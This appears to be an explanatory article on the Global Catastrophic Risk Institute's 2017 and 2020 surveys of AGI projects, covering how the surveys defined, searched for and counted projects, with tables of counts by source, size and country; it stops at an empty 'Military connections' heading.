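# Surveys of AGI projects: how many there are and what goals they state

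## What these surveys are and why they were made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains, much as people can. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to humanity as a whole, has twice tried to list every active project to build it. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 projects in 37 countries.

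Both are desk surveys. The authors read what the projects and others had published, such as journal papers, project websites and news articles, and sorted it into categories, without sending the projects a questionnaire. Two heads of listed projects, Ben Goertzel of OpenCog and SingularityNET and Marek Rosa of GoodAI, commented on drafts of the 2020 report, but its data come exclusively from open publications. This method misses projects that publish nothing, so Fitzgerald and colleagues give 72 as a lower bound. However, projects can't distort the count by declining to answer, and readers can check the surveys' judgments against the same sources.

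### AGI and related terms

Most AI is narrow, meaning that it handles one field or set of tasks. The 2020 report's example is Deep Blue, the computer that could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but at almost nothing else. AGI is broader but not necessarily highly sophisticated, although Fitzgerald and colleagues add that generality takes some sophistication and that people usually presume an AGI would be very capable. Counts of AGI projects in this sense can therefore include a company with a handful of staff as well as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

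Cognitive architecture is one of four other terms that overlap with AGI. It means the overall structure of an intelligent entity, but in practice it mostly refers to theoretical or computer models of how human and animal minds work. *Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) describes the architecture as whatever stays constant over time and across tasks, which includes the memories, the form in which they hold knowledge, and the processes that work on them. The beliefs stored in those memories can change while the architecture stays the same, just as one computer can run different programs. Soar, an architecture under development since the early 1980s, stores its know-how as if-then rules and makes one decision at a time. When its rules don't determine what to do next, it creates a new goal to work that out, then stores the solution as a new rule for similar situations.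 Some architectures model only attention or emotion and so count as narrow. Many others are general, and research on those overlaps with research on AGI.

A brain emulation is a working copy of a biological brain in a computer. GCRI treats emulations as a type of AGI because they would have general intelligence, though some writers classify them separately. Human-level AI has intelligence comparable to a person's, but it need not think as people do. For example, a chess program can search by brute force where a human player relies on intuition, and still play as well or better. Superintelligence is AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence. Writers often propose that it would develop from a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself.

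Fitzgerald and colleagues chose the term AGI because developers often use it, whereas "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" are uncommon in research and development. They saw narrow systems as less likely than AGI to transform the world. Some projects on their list do not describe their own work as AGI.

The meaning of "AGI" has since shifted. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, dates the research field to a 2006 book of the same name, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. About forty researchers attended a workshop that year, and a conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Many of these researchers added "general" to distinguish their work from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI. Wang observes that since ChatGPT, many people have taken AGI and large language models to be the same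 thing. The GCRI surveys use the older meaning. Their lists include OpenAI and DeepMind alongside Cyc, a hand-built store of commonsense knowledge begun in 1984, and NARS, Wang's own reasoning system.

### The gap the surveys were meant to fill

Baum explained the survey's purpose in a letter to GCRI's readers, which de Neufville posted in the *November Newsletter* in 2017. He wrote that there was plenty of research on the risks, ethics and politics of AGI, some of it GCRI's own, but that it had become largely disconnected from AGI research and development. The survey, which ran to 99 pages and took several months, was meant to supply the missing facts. The 2020 report, funded by a grant from the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation, keeps the same design and much of the text.

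By 2017 writers on AGI policy had proposed an international treaty, review boards for dangerous research, and global surveillance to find secret projects, but few of them could have named the projects these measures would govern. Fitzgerald and colleagues accept that writing about a technology that may be many years off will always be somewhat speculative. They argue, however, that work on it was already under way, and that facts about existing projects can guide current decisions. They wanted to survey the whole field because a treaty needs to cover the countries where the projects are, and a sample of famous projects could miss some of those countries.

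### Eleven earlier surveys

The 2020 report lists eleven surveys of AGI and related technologies that predate GCRI's. All were technical and were published between 2007 and 2016. Their purpose was to find out how the systems work, how far they had progressed and which approaches looked promising.

Most examined a few systems closely. Langley and colleagues reviewed four architectures, which they called "only a small sample". They chose ones that appeared often in the literature and that differed in how far they try to explain human behaviour. Thórisson and Helgason (2012), in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, compared nine systems against an imaginary exploration robot that must cope without preparation on Mars or in the Amazon jungle. They examined how each system deals with real time, limited resources, learning, and learning how to learn, and they too said they did not attempt an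 exhaustive review. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, covered a broader range of topics, including rival definitions of AGI, families of design and ways of measuring progress. The 2020 report draws on this work for its definitions of AGI and human-level AI.

In 2010 Samsonovich reviewed an online table of cognitive architectures that the developers had filled in themselves. Of the earlier surveys described here, this one is the most like a questionnaire, but the developers described their designs rather than their goals.

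Fitzgerald and colleagues say that all of this earlier work deals with "select noteworthy examples". That is a little unfair to Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), who made much the same criticism in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, saying that most previous surveys covered the same dozen well-established architectures. They gathered 195 names from 17 sources and estimated that there were around 300 architectures in total, at least a third of them active. They reviewed 84, of which 49 were active.

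Even so, Kotseruba and Tsotsos's catalogue could not have served GCRI's purpose. It generally included only working systems with a practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. It also left out DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, because they judged that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) was solving practical problems and did not yet amount to a unified model of intelligence. That choice is defensible in a history of ideas about the mind, but it is a serious omission for someone who wants to know which organisations might build AGI. GCRI's 2020 list has DeepMind among its four largest projects. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also found that only a small number of architectures explicitly pursue AGI, so their total of 300 is not comparable with GCRI's 45.

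### Coding: from text to counts

The GCRI authors turned pages of prose into numbers by coding, a standard social science method unrelated to programming. A researcher sets up categories with written rules, reads the material, and assigns each case to a category. The cases can then be counted.

Under the 2020 rules, any identifiable military connection counts, even money for basic research with no military use in view. A university group that thanks a military research agency for a grant at the end of a paper is therefore coded "yes". A project that states it does not work with militaries is coded "no", and a project is coded "unspecified" if the sources do not settle the matter. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded 72 projects this way and found nine with military connections. The count depends partly on the rule, and would have been smaller if they had included only work on weapons.

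Some entries need hardly any judgment, such as listing the University of Southern California as an academic institution in the United States. Others need a lot, including whether something counts as an AGI project at all. The authors drew their categories from earlier literature and their own knowledge of the subject, then revised them as they read. They also changed a few of the 2017 entries after reconsidering them. They acknowledge that other researchers might read the same material differently, and they offer the results as "one take" on the field.

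### The seven attributes

Both surveys record seven attributes of each project. Nearly every attribute relates to a dispute in the earlier writing on risk and policy, which Fitzgerald and colleagues review at length.

- Institution type: whether a project sits in a university, a company, a government body, a nonprofit or no institution at all. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had proposed review boards to restrict dangerous AGI research, with universities chiefly in mind, and such boards would miss much of the field if most projects were in companies.
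- Open-source code: whether outsiders can obtain the project's program code. Goertzel favoured open development because large corporations tend to concentrate wealth and bend government policy, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that giving everyone the same code could tighten a race to build AGI first.
- Military connections. Carl Shulman had worried that nations would pursue AGI for economic and military dominance, with destabilising effects on world politics.
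- Nationality. Grant Wilson had outlined an international treaty and Matthew Scherer a scheme of regulation for the United States alone, and how much either could achieve depends on where the projects are.
- Stated goals: what the project and its members say their AGI is for. Developers who regard AGI as an intellectual pursuit are likelier to see building it as worthwhile in itself and to pay little attention to its dangers.
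- Engagement on safety: whether a project works on making AGI safe, merely acknowledges the issue, or dismisses it. Much of the policy literature supposes that some developers will take too little care, and this attribute gives that supposition some evidence.
- Size, as a rough stand-in for the ability to build AGI. Talent, funding, computing power and the soundness of the technical approach may matter more, but they are much harder to judge from public sources, and the authors warn that size could mislead.

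The bare number of projects interested them as well, since one theoretical model has the danger rising as more projects compete.

### How the surveys differ from polls of experts

People often use "AGI survey" to mean a poll of experts on when AGI will arrive. Baum helped run one of these polls years before the GCRI surveys, which cover AGI projects instead.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers held in Washington, DC, in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others worked at research organisations or in companies, and one was a patent attorney. The pollsters asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality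 science, and surpassing humans. They also asked how much sooner this would happen with $100 billion a year in funding.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers for AI passing the Turing test as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The promise of huge funding moved the dates by only a few years. AI Impacts, which collects such forecasts, cautions that people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic about AGI's timing than other experts.

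In one question relevant to the GCRI surveys, the poll's respondents estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a company seeking profit. Four of them put it above 60% whoever the builder was. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so most thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. These builders were hypothetical, while the desk surveys look for actual ones, about half of which were private corporations in 2020.

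Polls of this kind have since become much larger and more precisely worded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew on 2,778 AI researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected AGI in this sense by 2050. GCRI's definition is too broad to be much use for forecasting a date, but it suits a list of projects better than this one does because most projects have never specified their target so closely.

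The two methods also have different sources of error. Answers to a poll depend on who takes part and can change substantially with the framing of the question, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. A desk survey has no respondents, so its errors come from what the search missed, how the coder read the text, and what the projects chose to publish. A questionnaire to the developers could at least partly overcome the last of these, because they could mention unpublished plans. It would resemble a poll, but the respondents would be describing their own projects instead of forecasting the future of the field. They might still decline to reply, or repeat the polished answer on their website.

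## What counts as an active AGI project

Before Fitzgerald and colleagues could code anyone's goals, they had to decide who belonged on the list. They explain their rules in prose, but a reader who wants to check an entry can apply them as a series of steps:

1. Look for a visible update between 2018 and 2020. A project without one is inactive.
2. Check that the project is trying to build an intelligent system. Groups that only study brains, design chips, make tools or work on safety do not qualify.
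3. If the project works only on deep learning and related techniques, admit it only if it explicitly says that it is trying to build AGI.
4. Admit any other project that identifies as AGI, or that does research and development towards something "considered to be AGI, human-level intelligence, or superintelligence".
5. Take out projects that use the AGI label but show little or no work on AGI.

Outside deep learning, a project can qualify by calling itself AGI or by doing work that is considered AGI. The rule does not specify who has to consider it AGI, so in practice the authors decide. They borrow Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set", and the total of 72 depends on which borderline projects they counted.

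### The three-year window

The update can be a research paper, a blog post or a change to a website. It does not have to show progress, because the authors accept that a group might be doing its research in private. To date a project, they read what it had published and checked the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. If a website went up in 2018 and gives 2016 as the founding year, they count the project as active in 2020, and also in 2017 because the window for that year runs from 2015 to 2017.

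A project that was active at any time in the three-year window stays on the list even if it has since closed. The 72 projects include Uber AI Labs, the AI research division that Uber shut down in 2020, and Brain2Bot, a small Nevada company that ran only from about 2015 to 2019. They also include Astrum, a Canadian company that may have had no full-time employees after its founder took a job elsewhere. Fewer than 72 projects were therefore still running when the survey was finished.

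A long window makes sense for university groups, which can easily go a year between papers, but it still leaves room for judgment. The 2020 survey counts the Robot Brain Project, whose code had not changed recently, partly because the project seemed more active on Twitter. It excludes Automorph as inactive. Automorph was an explicit AGI project that its founder says ran from April to September 2017. Excluding it is right for 2020, but by the survey's own rule it seems to belong on the list of 2017 projects that was revised in hindsight, which includes BasicAI, a similar small project.

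### The special rule for deep learning

The condition in step 3 applies only to deep learning projects. ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition at Carnegie Mellon University, is on the list even though its website describes it purely as academic research, a description that would exclude a deep learning laboratory.

Researchers disagreed at the time about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Paul Christiano had argued that people might extend it into AGI, while Gary Marcus, Pei Wang and others thought it was fundamentally limited. Fitzgerald and colleagues took no side and gave two practical reasons for the exclusion: there were too many deep learning projects to assess one by one, and the projects would dominate the results if they were all included, yielding only the "unremarkable finding" that there was a lot of deep learning work.

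The point about workload is hard to dismiss. Three authors, with some research assistance, collected most of their data in four months and wrote up every project under seven headings. The number of projects was also growing. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper on the approach that one of the 72 projects is named after, dates the start of many projects to around 2015, when deep learning began to advance steadily. But a shortage of time is also a reason to take a sample or set a minimum size. Coding the twenty largest deep learning laboratories would probably have been less work than coding the 30 listed projects with about five or fewer full-time staff.

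The worry that deep learning projects would swamp the real AGI projects is weaker, because it assumes that deep learning cannot lead to AGI, which is disputed. If it can, those projects belong on the list. The survey comes close to conceding this in its discussion of limitations, where it states that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from these techniques, with major consequences for policy.

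Deep learning has since come to dominate AI, including the work of the companies that say they are building AGI. The rule still tended to include the most ambitious laboratories, because they usually announced their ambition. *The whole brain architecture approach* notes that DeepMind's AGI work centres on deep learning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), but DeepMind is on the list because it said openly that it wanted general AI. OpenAI qualified for the same reason, as would any company that announces today that it is building AGI.

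The authors excluded Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group, because they judged it "not sufficiently focused on AGI", although its researchers had worked on AGI with DeepMind. Members of Google Brain helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023. A rule based on developers' stated goals will miss a group that makes a crucial advance without saying that it wants AGI.

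The exclusion has a better defence than either of the reasons given for it. The survey was meant to find out what projects intend AGI for, and a laboratory that never mentions AGI has no stated intention that could be classified. Adding hundreds of such laboratories would mostly have increased the "unspecified" total. This defence works for goals, but not for the number of projects or the map of countries. A treaty would have to cover any laboratory capable of building AGI, whatever it called its work.

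The exclusion also depends heavily on a word without a settled meaning. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that most references to AGI create an illusion of consensus, and it cites Summerfield's remark that nobody really knows what an AGI would look like. Two laboratories with the same methods could therefore be classified differently because only one likes the term.

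### What the authors left out

Fitzgerald and colleagues documented many of the candidates they rejected, so readers can see where they drew the line. Besides the 72 active projects, they recorded three other groups. They did not record the remaining candidates, which they judged not worth including.

The smallest group has five projects that were active in 2017 but not in 2020, and for which the survey had new information. One was Maluuba, a Montréal company that Microsoft bought in 2017 and then absorbed. The survey codes these five in full because they count towards the 2017 figures.

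A further 69 are "other notable projects". Each entry gives the reason the project was considered, often that it appeared in Goertzel's 2014 review, and the reason it was left out. Forty were inactive, 15 were not research and development, and 29 were not AGI. These figures add up to 84 because some projects were left out for more than one reason. The inactive ones are largely academic, such as OSCAR, which the late John Pollock ran at the University of Arizona from around 1995 to 2005. Eight had been on the 2017 list. The list of other notable projects was not meant to be complete, so 69 is not an estimate of how many there are.

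The remaining 39 described themselves as AGI projects but showed little or no AGI work. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code, or Crunchbase, a database of companies. The survey describes them as mostly small corporate projects, though 31 of the 39 entries link to GitHub pages, many of them belonging to individuals. Some are plainly not AGI, such as a program that plays checkers and a library for handling dates and times. Others are harder to judge. Three companies advertised AGI on Crunchbase but had websites that did not work, and the maker of an assistant called Lisa claimed that it ran on AGI. The survey acknowledges that some of the 39 may be doing AGI research, and suggests that others use the term for publicity.

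Excluding these 39 projects fits awkwardly with the survey's rule on activity. The survey does not require an active project to show progress, because its research might be private, yet it rejects these 39 for lack of public evidence of research. It also includes some projects on very little evidence. The entry for Astrum cites hardly anything beyond its mission of "making AGI a reality within the next decade". Intelligent Artifacts, which claims to have already built "a true AGI", is included, while Lisa is not. Intelligent Artifacts had published some code, but the two differ only in degree. Including all 39 would raise the total from 72 to 111.

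### Cases near the line

The survey lists Blue Brain, a project in Lausanne that builds detailed digital simulations of the mouse brain, as a brain emulation project. It excludes two other large brain research projects, the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and Brain/MINDS in Japan, as basic neuroscience. Distinguishing between simulating a brain and studying one is sensible, but Blue Brain's stated purposes are to understand the brain and to help computing, robotics and medicine, and a simulated mouse would be far from human-level intelligence. A stricter coder could reasonably drop it, and perhaps also the Human Brain Project, which combines brain simulation with a great deal of other neuroscience. Dropping both would leave only DeepMind and OpenAI among the four projects that the survey classes as large.

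The survey excludes groups that work only on AI safety, because they do not try to build AGI. It lists two, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that does mathematical research on making advanced AI safe. The survey's figures on safety therefore cover only projects that try to build AGI. It also excludes computer chips, even the Tianjic chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose designers say they want to stimulate AGI development.

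The survey found no AGI project at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony or Twitter, despite a careful search. This is evidence only about what the companies had made public. Apple has a reputation for secrecy and, according to the survey, might be working on AGI without any visible sign. Salesforce's chief scientist reportedly hoped to build AGI, but the survey found no such project there.

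They included some other companies on weaker evidence. Baidu Research is on the list because it said in 2018 that it was working on AGI, although AGI no longer seemed to be a significant theme there by 2020. Tencent's AI laboratory does not name AGI among its research interests, but it is listed because the company believed that a program for playing a popular video game would eventually help it towards AGI. Microsoft Research AI is included because it wanted to develop "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence", though much of the work of its more than 100 researchers had no specific connection with AGI.

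Including Tencent while leaving out Google Brain is hard to defend, because Google Brain had done AGI research with DeepMind. The survey seems to have given more weight to a company's own statement than to its research. That is consistent with the deep learning rule, but it makes the list a poor guide to which large companies were most likely to build AGI.

The headline figures count every listed project equally, whatever its size. He4o is a GitHub project by a single developer in China who hopes to "improve everyone's life", and OpenAI had received a billion dollars from Microsoft, but each adds one to the total and one to the number of projects with humanitarian goals. The smallest projects appear to be hobbies that take up less than one person's working time, while the largest have more than 100 full-time staff. Counting only projects rated medium or larger, which means roughly 15 or more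 full-time staff, would have given a total of 19. The size ratings are published, so readers can make such counts themselves.

### Where one project ends and another begins

Baum found in 2017 that many of the projects shared staff or parent organisations, or worked together. Fitzgerald and colleagues found the same in 2020, though less so among the projects new to their survey. They never define what counts as a single project, but they usually give a separate entry to work that has its own name and its own website or code page.

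This produces some pairs of closely related projects. Goertzel leads both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET uses OpenCog's technology. Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which share a lead institution and a research strategy. The China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence both belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A research assistant in Pei Wang's group at Temple University created ANSNA as a variation on Wang's NARS. Merging each pair would reduce the total to 68.

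Many other links are looser. The head of the AIXI project was on leave at DeepMind, DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on safety, and both OpenAI and Microsoft Research AI had ties to Microsoft. The survey lists eleven links between pairs of projects, including the four close ones. Merging every linked pair would leave 61 projects, but it would absurdly count DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft Research AI and AIXI as a single project.

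Splitting projects by institution raises the total. Four projects span two types of institution, including Soar, which belongs to both the University of Michigan and a spinoff company, and OpenAI, which has both a nonprofit and a company. The Human Brain Project would add far more to the count, since its website listed 140 participating institutions.

| How to count | Total |
|---|---|
| Merge every pair for which the authors mention a link | 61 |
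| Merge only the four close pairs | 68 |
| As published | 72 |
| Split the four projects that span two types of institution | 76 |
| Count each institution in the Human Brain Project separately | 211 |

The plausible choices change the total by at most four in either direction, much less than the 39 projects rejected for lack of AGI work. Merging matters more for the smaller categories. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project would become one large project instead of two. Merging SingularityNET into OpenCog, which is based in the United States, would remove the Netherlands from the list of countries that lead a project, because no other listed project is based there. It would also reduce the number of projects with unspecified goals by one, because the survey found no stated goal for OpenCog but four for SingularityNET.

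The best way to count projects depends on the purpose. For a study of competition between developers, OpenCog and SingularityNET should probably count as one project, since Goertzel leads both and is unlikely to make them race each other. Someone drafting a treaty should count them separately, because they come under different national laws.

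## How projects were found and how many there were

The number of projects a survey counts depends on how widely it searches as well as on its rules for inclusion. GCRI counted 45 projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020, but most of the increase came from a wider search that found projects that already existed in 2017.

### Where the authors looked

To find projects for his 2017 survey, Baum relied heavily on the writings of the AGI community. He went through the eleven technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences. He also used two online lists of AGI projects, keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, and what he already knew. When these led him to further papers and websites, he searched those too.

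Fitzgerald and colleagues started from his list of 45 and checked whether each project was still active. They read the journal issues and conference proceedings from 2018 to 2020, consulted the eleven surveys again, and ran new keyword searches in Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn, the professional networking site. They then added three sources:

- Crunchbase, the database of companies. A start-up can have a profile there without having published any research.
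- GitHub, where programmers can tag their code with terms such as "AGI".
- Suggestions from readers of the 2017 survey. Marek Rosa of GoodAI, Olga Afanasjeva and Colin Hales sent some in.

They also sent a draft of the new report to selected colleagues, partly to ask whether it had missed anyone.

Each source favours a particular kind of project. Journals and conference proceedings are good for finding academics, who have to publish. Crunchbase lists companies, and GitHub has projects from anyone who shares code, including people who work on AGI in their spare time. Adding a source can therefore change what the typical project looks like as well as the number found.

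The report does not give the search terms or the number of candidates considered, so another team could follow the same steps but not repeat the search exactly.

### What each source contributed

The 2020 list has 33 projects from Baum's list and 39 that are new to it. Fitzgerald and colleagues report how they found the new ones:

| Source | New projects |
|---|---|
| Crunchbase | 14 |
| GitHub | 11 |
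| Readers' suggestions | 1 |
| Methods already used in 2017 | 13 |
| Total | 39 |

Two thirds of the new projects came from sources that Baum had not used. According to the 2020 survey, the search would have found only 13 new projects without those sources. The 2020 total would then have been 46, almost the same as in 2017, and readers would probably have concluded that the field was not growing.

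That calculation assumes that the older methods would have missed every project credited to the newer ones. This is probably not quite true, since a company with a Crunchbase profile usually has a website that Google can find. The report credits each project to one source and doesn't say whether others would also have led to it. The figure of 46 is therefore probably a little low.

All 14 projects found through Crunchbase are private companies. GitHub produced five companies and six other projects, most of which have no institution behind them. It also produced many irrelevant candidates. The authors accepted 11 projects from GitHub, while 31 of the 39 candidates they rejected for lack of AGI work have GitHub pages. Someone repeating the survey today would probably spend much of their time on GitHub discarding chatbots and student exercises.

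### Three datasets

The counts of 45 and 72 differ because both the field and the search changed. To separate these effects, Fitzgerald and colleagues checked which of their newly found projects had already been active in 2017 and identified 24. They also found BasicAI, which had been active in 2017 but had since stopped. Adding these 25 projects to Baum's 45 gives an updated 2017 total of 70.

| | Active in 2017 | Active in 2020 |
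|---|---|---|
| On Baum's list | 45 | 33 |
| First found in 2020, but already active in 2017 | 25 | 24 |
| Started after 2017 | – | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 72 |

(The introduction to the report's appendix gives 70 as the number of projects active in 2020. This is a slip, as the appendix has 72 entries.)

The published total rose by 27, but 25 of that increase came from projects that existed in 2017 and that Baum had missed. The other two are the field's net growth, as 15 projects started and 13 stopped. On these figures, better searching accounts for about 93% of the apparent growth.

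Changes in how projects were coded matter much less. The survey applies the 2020 rules to all three datasets and lists 46 entries that differ from the 2017 report. In 22 cases the project itself had changed, for example by gaining a partner in another country. Another 18 differ because the rules changed, and six correct errors or oversights.

The net increase of two is less certain than it looks, because only the 2017 count benefits from hindsight. Six of its 70 projects had no public presence in 2017 and were discovered later. The 2020 count cannot include such projects. Among projects that were publicly visible at the time of each count, the increase is eight, from 64 to 72.

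Another bias works in the opposite direction. Of the 45 projects that Baum found in 2017, 12 (27%) had stopped by 2020, compared with only one of the 25 found later. The obscure projects are unlikely to have been so much more durable, so those that folded between 2017 and 2020 were probably hard to find in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that some profiles from 2017 may have vanished from Crunchbase and GitHub, but they think this unlikely because profiles there tend to stay online after a project ends. They conclude that 70 is probably about right. However, an old profile may not show that the project was still active in 2017.

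The 2017 count can be roughly corrected by assuming that the projects Baum missed survived at the same rate as those he found, 33 out of 45. The 24 known survivors among the missed projects would then come from an original group of about 33, making the 2017 total about 78. Adding six unseen projects to the 2020 count also gives 78. The exact match is a coincidence, and the assumed survival rate may be wrong. But the estimates suggest that the number of projects hardly changed in those three years, and that the evidence can't show whether it rose or fell.

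### Which projects stopped

Although the total stayed steady, nearly a fifth of the projects in the updated 2017 set were inactive in 2020, and about a fifth of the 2020 projects were new.

Many of the projects that stopped were academic and depended on one person. SNePS, a system for reasoning and understanding language with publications going back to 1969, became inactive when Stuart Shapiro retired from the State University of New York at Buffalo. MicroPsi stopped after Joscha Bach left Harvard for a company called the AI Foundation. Claes Strannegård gave up a project called Alice in Wonderland and moved to Animats, which is also on the list. This reduced the count by one, although he was still working on AGI.

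Between 2017 and 2020, the number of projects based at least partly in universities fell from 21 to 15, while the number in private companies rose from 32 to 39. Fitzgerald and colleagues say the academic decline may continue, because senior researchers lead some of the remaining projects, which could end when they retire. They suggest that the corporate growth may mean AGI research had begun to bring in short-term profits, or may simply reflect general enthusiasm for AI. Survivorship bias may also have exaggerated the corporate growth, since the 2017 set may lack start-ups that failed before 2020.

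### What the 2017 survey missed

Baum found 45 of at least 70 projects, or at most 64%. It would be fairer to leave out the six that had no public presence at the time, which raises his score to 70%. His success depended heavily on size, as a comparison of the original and updated 2017 sets shows:

| Size (approximate full-time staff) | Active in 2017 | Found by Baum | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
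| Small (up to 5) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Graphen, a New York company founded in 2017 by a former IBM scientist, was the only medium-sized or larger project he missed.

Of the 25 missing projects, 21 were in private companies and only one was academic, as one would expect from a search that relied so much on a journal and a conference series. Academic projects outnumber private-company projects by 20 to 11 in Baum's original list, but the updated set for the same year has 32 company projects and 21 academic ones.

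The correction matters for policy. In 2017 Baum concluded that the large number of academic projects made research policy, such as review boards, important. The 2020 report puts more weight on how companies govern themselves and how governments regulate them. Most of the evidence for this shift came from companies that already existed in 2017 but that the 2017 survey had missed. The wider search also changed the mix of stated goals, because companies tend to describe their goals differently from universities.

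### Why 72 is a lower bound

Fitzgerald and colleagues give several reasons why the true number of projects could be higher.

They searched only in English, but still found some projects described in other languages. They used Google Translate to read the website of Binary Neurons Network, a Russian project, and the description of He4o, a Chinese one. Both have GitHub pages, however, and a group that publishes only in Chinese, Russian or Korean would have been much harder to find. No project on the list has Germany as its lead country, which may be because there were none or because the search missed them. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later used open sources to try to find out who in China was working towards general AI.

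Some projects may be secret. A government that wanted AGI for strategic advantage would have good reason to classify the work, and a desk survey could not find it. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on brain-like computing and autonomous systems. They think such work might be a step towards AGI, though neither programme states that as its aim. They consider unannounced private projects more likely than secret military ones.

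The 2020 survey gives some evidence about unannounced projects, since six projects became visible only after 2017: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. Mind Simulation, for instance, began in Russia in 2014, but its website dates from 2020, according to the Internet Archive. The survey infers that about six projects may have been similarly invisible in 2020.

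This estimate is reasonable as a rough guide, but it has errors in both directions. The archive's first copy of a website may be later than the website itself. The copy cited for Olbrain is from 7 January 2018, so Olbrain missed being counted as visible in 2017 by a week at most. But some projects that were hidden in 2017 were probably still hidden in 2020, and others will have closed without ever having a website. If Mind Simulation's six-year delay is at all common, three years is too short a wait to count all the projects hidden in 2017.

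The results by size show that a public project with 15 or more staff is hard to miss. They don't show whether secret projects were missed, because a secret project would be absent from both surveys and so would not appear among Baum's omissions. Discovering a large classified programme would change people's view of AGI far more than discovering a missed hobby project.

### Why the total can't be estimated from the overlap

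There is a standard way to estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Biologists call it capture-recapture and use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and see how many of the fish have marks. If half of them do, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. The formula is

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

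where N is the whole population, n1 is the size of the first catch, n2 is the size of the second, and m is the number of fish in both.

If two surveys search for AGI projects independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many projects both missed. As an invented example, suppose a second team had searched for projects active in 2017 without seeing Baum's list of 45, and had found 50, of which 30 were also on his. The estimated total would be 45 × 50 / 30, or 75 projects.

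The method requires the two lists to be independent, so that being on the first doesn't make a project likelier to be on the second. Here, being on the first list guarantees being on the second, because Fitzgerald and colleagues began with Baum's 45 projects and kept all of them in the updated 2017 set. So n1 is 45, n2 is 70 and m is 45, and the formula gives 45 × 70 / 45 = 70, which is the length of the second list. It would give that result however many projects remained undiscovered.

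The 2020 survey reports sources only for the new projects. If it had recorded every source that led to each project, its search might still have supported an estimate of the total number. The records could have shown, for example, how many of Baum's companies a Crunchbase search found by itself. Even with fuller records, the estimate would probably be too low, because well-known projects appear in every source, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. A future survey would be better if two people searched separately and compared their results only at the end.

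### Who runs the 72 projects, and where

Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 39 are in private companies, 15 in academic institutions, six in nonprofits, six in publicly traded companies, and three in government bodies. Seven have no institution. These figures add up to 76 because four projects have two types of institution.

Only the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belong entirely to a government. Governments fund much more than they run. For example, the European Commission committed $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, which the survey counts as academic.

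The United States is the lead country for 32 projects, or 44%. China leads five, the United Kingdom four, and Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland three each. India leads two and 15 other countries lead one each. Two projects have no stated location. The wider search lowered the American share, because the United States leads 18 of the 33 projects from Baum's list but only 14 of the 39 new ones.

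The survey's figure of 37 countries is less reliable. Only 23 of these lead a project, and the other 14 are only partners. Six of those 14 (Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain) are included only because they take part in the Human Brain Project. A country can also count as a partner just because it hosts a branch office, such as Baidu's in California or Tencent's in Seattle. The survey also lists the United States as a partner of NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, because one of its founders lives in Texas.

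Other decisions lower the number of countries. ACT-R's website lists 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries, but it was unclear which were still active, so the survey recorded none of them. According to the survey, a looser rule would have added countries such as Mexico, Morocco and Sri Lanka. The lead countries are a better guide to where the work takes place.

### Military connections

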